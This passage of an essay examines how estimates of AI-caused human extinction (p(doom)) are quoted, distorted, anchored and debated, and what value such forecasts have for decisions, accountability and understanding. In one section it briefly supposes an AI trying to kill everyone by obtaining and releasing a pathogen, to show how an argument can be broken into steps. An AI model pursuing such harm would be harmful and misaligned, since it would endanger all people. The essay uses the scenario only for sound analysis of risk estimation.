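Hubinger's figure changed as people repeated it. Maxwell's headline changed "more than 10 per cent" to 10 per cent, and the article added the condition "without proper safeguards", which isn't in the post it quotes. Shendruk gave the deadline as 2030, which shortened the period from ten years to a little over four. If the risk is spread evenly over time, that raises the annual risk for a 10 per cent chance from about 1 to 2.4 per cent. Cantrill (2026), in *The contagion of fear*, credited the percentage to both Hubinger and Coxon, although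 the posts by Coxon that Maxwell and Stanciuc quote don't contain a percentage.

Giving a range doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Rowe and Beard cite an estimate, with 90 per cent confidence, that the annual chance of accidental nuclear war between America and Russia is between 0.001 and 7 per cent. They say officials and journalists tend to turn such a range into a single figure. The midpoint of this range is 3.5 per cent, but its geometric mean is about 0.08 per cent, more than 40 times lower. Other readers may decide they can ignore the danger because so little is known about it, though Rowe and Beard think a high upper limit is a reason to pay more attention.

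Published figures can also influence later ones, an effect psychologists call anchoring. Suppose one forecaster privately puts the risk at 4 per cent and another at 40. If they answer separately, their average is 22 per cent. If the second sees the first's answer and moves halfway towards it, the average falls to 13 per cent, because the first forecaster's opinion now counts more than once. Scribner reports that Amodei has given 10 to 25 per cent and Musk around 20, close to Hinton's range. Readers can't tell whether these men reached similar figures independently. Cantrill worries that the number of frightened experts will itself be treated as evidence.

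Cantrill also recalls a student prank in which he told a room full of people writing term papers that a virus was spreading through their computers. They panicked, some lost work, and others refused to believe him when he admitted it was a joke, which shows how hard it is to withdraw a false alarm. But Cantrill knew his warning was false, whereas Hubinger believed what he reported. Keeping quiet about a real danger can also do harm.

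Harford makes a different complaint, that AI companies have drawn attention away from nuclear war, pandemics, financial crises and climate change. The most dangerous risks, he writes, are the ones people stop watching because they are busy worrying about something else. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) reports contrary evidence about individuals, at least for harms from AI itself. In an experiment by Hoes and Gilardi, reading about existential risk made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about AI's present harms. However, people can worry about several things at once more easily than a parliament can debate them, and the experiment doesn't show whether concern about extinction diverts budgets or regulators' time from other risks.

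Some critics add that talk of extinction creates hype and investment, which distract people from present harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) offers the simpler explanation that ChatGPT increased investment in AI and that the investment made people worry more about extinction.

### Asking people for their p(doom)

In online forums, people who take the risk from AI seriously argue about whether "What's your p(doom)?" is a good question. A podcast host who asks it of guests says he may learn only about one bit of information from the answer, namely whether the guest's figure is between 10 and 90 per cent. More than a third of guests fall outside that range, either because they reject such probabilities or because they give a figure like 0.1 per cent.

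If exactly a third of guests are outside the range, asking one guest whether they are inside it yields about 0.92 of a bit of information, compared with 0.29 of a bit in a group where 95 per cent are inside. The host accepts that debating whether the answer is 30 or 70 per cent would waste time among people who mostly agree. The question is therefore most useful with strangers, for choosing what to ask next.

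Critics reply that p(doom) estimates are ambiguous in ways that people don't notice. Someone may expect AI to kill 99.999 per cent of humanity and still give a p(doom) near zero, because 80,000 survivors would mean that humanity wasn't extinct. People may also have different periods in mind, such as five years or a century. "I'm worried about AI" is just as vague, but listeners know this and will ask what the speaker means. Defenders say that the questioner can define the terms. They add that some specialists talk cheerfully about their work while privately thinking that disaster is likely, and often reveal this only when someone asks for a number.

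The critics would rather ask what has changed a person's mind than ask for their p(doom). Take a pessimist who starts with odds of 99 to 1 that humanity will die out, then learns of a promising safety technique and moves to 9 to 1. The pessimist's p(doom) is still 90 per cent, which sounds hopeless, but the technique has cut the odds by a factor of 11. The same evidence would take someone who started at even odds down to about 8 per cent. A listener told only the 90 per cent figure would not learn about this evidence, which they could use to update their own estimate.

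Comparing estimates can still show people that they disagree, and follow-up questions can show where. One participant in the 2022 tournament found it frustrating to argue about a carefully defined p(doom), but learned from it that the main dispute was over whether AI would transform the world this century. Two people who give 1 and 20 per cent may have judged the same arguments differently, or one may simply never have heard them. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many machine learning experts had little exposure to the basic ideas of AI safety.

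Disagreement can also lead people to investigate. Gowers had always worried more about climate change than about AI, but he knew that many intelligent people disagreed with him and that he had thought about AI much less. When he joined the safety panel, he decided to think seriously about the risk. That could eventually affect what he works on, so this benefit too may depend on a later choice.

### Holding forecasters to account

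According to Harford, only some predictions are meant to help people make better decisions. Others are small talk, which he compares to snack food. Some attract attention or build a reputation, whether or not they come true. The early economic forecaster Roger Babson did well by advertising his more successful predictions. A prediction can also save the forecaster's life. When Louis XI of France was planning to execute his astrologer and asked him to predict his own death, the astrologer replied that he would die three days before the king.

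The psychologist Philip Tetlock found that experts often escape blame by forecasting vaguely. His remedy was to define the event, set a deadline and wait. As Harford notes, this doesn't work well for human extinction. Nobody would be left to check the forecast if it happened, and survival would be only weak evidence about which forecaster was right. Suppose one forecaster gives a 10 per cent chance of extinction by 2036 and another gives 0.1 per cent, and a reader considers them equally likely to be right. If humanity is still here in 2036, the reader's confidence in the first forecaster should fall only from 50 to about 47 per cent.

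People can hold Hubinger to account much sooner for the other half of his statement. Anyone can ask Anthropic next year whether it has a plan for aligning superintelligence, and judge the answer without knowing his p(doom). Such checks help people decide whom to trust, so they too are valuable mainly for later decisions.

### Finding the weak step in an argument

Baum observes that decision-makers often learn more from an analysis than from its result, which suggests another reason to make an estimate. To calculate a probability, an analyst has to spell out the steps that would lead to extinction, and someone may then notice that one of them is weak or undefined. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, tries this with a standard formula that calculates risk by multiplying hazard, exposure (the value of what is exposed to the hazard)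 and vulnerability. The exposure is clear enough, since it is everyone's life, but the hazard is just "AI", which Benthall finds too imprecise to assess.

Numbers make this kind of criticism more precise. Suppose AI could kill everyone only by trying to do so, obtaining a suitable pathogen, and releasing it in a way that leaves no survivors. If the chance of all three steps is above 10 per cent, the chance of each step, given the ones before it, must also be above 10 per cent. A biologist who showed that the last step has only a 1 per cent chance would refute the estimate without needing an opinion about AI. Cantrill's main objection has this form. He argues that intelligence alone isn't enough to act on the physical world, and that robots aren't improving fast enough to change that within a decade. Someone who disagrees can reply with evidence about robots, or describe a route that doesn't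 need them.

People can get this benefit without believing the final figure, and a diagram of the steps would provide some of it. An accurate figure doesn't guarantee the benefit either. Harford tells of a mainframe computer company whose planners carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power. Their total may have been right, but they hadn't considered whether people would get that power from mainframes or from laptops and games consoles. Similarly, an analyst could estimate the probability of extinction correctly and still prepare for the wrong disaster.

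Finding a weak step often helps people act, because it shows where a safeguard would do the most good. But it would improve their understanding even if they could do nothing about the danger, and some philosophers think understanding is valuable in itself.

### Accuracy for its own sake

Veritism, a term from the philosopher Alvin Goldman, is the view that true belief is the basic aim of inquiry. For credences, the corresponding aim is accuracy, which means being confident of what is true and doubtful of what is false. A common measure of inaccuracy is the squared difference between the credence and 1 if the event happens, or 0 if it doesn't. A credence of 20 per cent gets a penalty of 0.04 if the event doesn't happen and 0.64 if it does.

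On this measure, information can have value even when it changes no decision. The foundation that thought p was equally likely to be 5 or 30 per cent had an average credence of 17.5 per cent, and should expect a penalty of about 0.144. Learning which figure was right would reduce the expected penalty to about 0.129. The information would therefore improve expected accuracy by about 0.016 without changing the foundation's choice. Someone who values accuracy for its own sake can reject the premise that estimates are useful only for improving decisions.

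It doesn't follow that estimating the probability of extinction is a good use of time. Someone with no idea which of two unfamiliar rivers is longer can look up the answer in a minute and cut their expected penalty from 0.25 to zero, a gain 16 times as large. If all accuracy counts equally, people should read almanacs instead of studying extinction. Veritists can avoid this conclusion by saying that some truths matter more than others, but then they have to explain why. If the reason is that people might prevent extinction, the value of the estimate again depends on action.

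An estimate could also be worth making for the sake of understanding. Cosmologists study how the universe will end, and few people think this knowledge is worthless just because nobody can change the outcome. Whether humanity will survive the century is at least as interesting. Someone who wants to know simply because they are human has a reason to look into it that doesn't depend on anyone's decisions.

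Curiosity is also a reason to study other questions, and progress on this one is slow. In the 2023 exercise, eight weeks of study and debate hardly changed the sceptics' median estimate. Participants probably gained more from learning each other's arguments. A person can also get an accurate number by luck, or by copying someone else's, and understand nothing about the danger. Curiosity is therefore a better reason to study how crops would fail after a nuclear war, or how an engineered virus would spread, than to refine the overall estimate.
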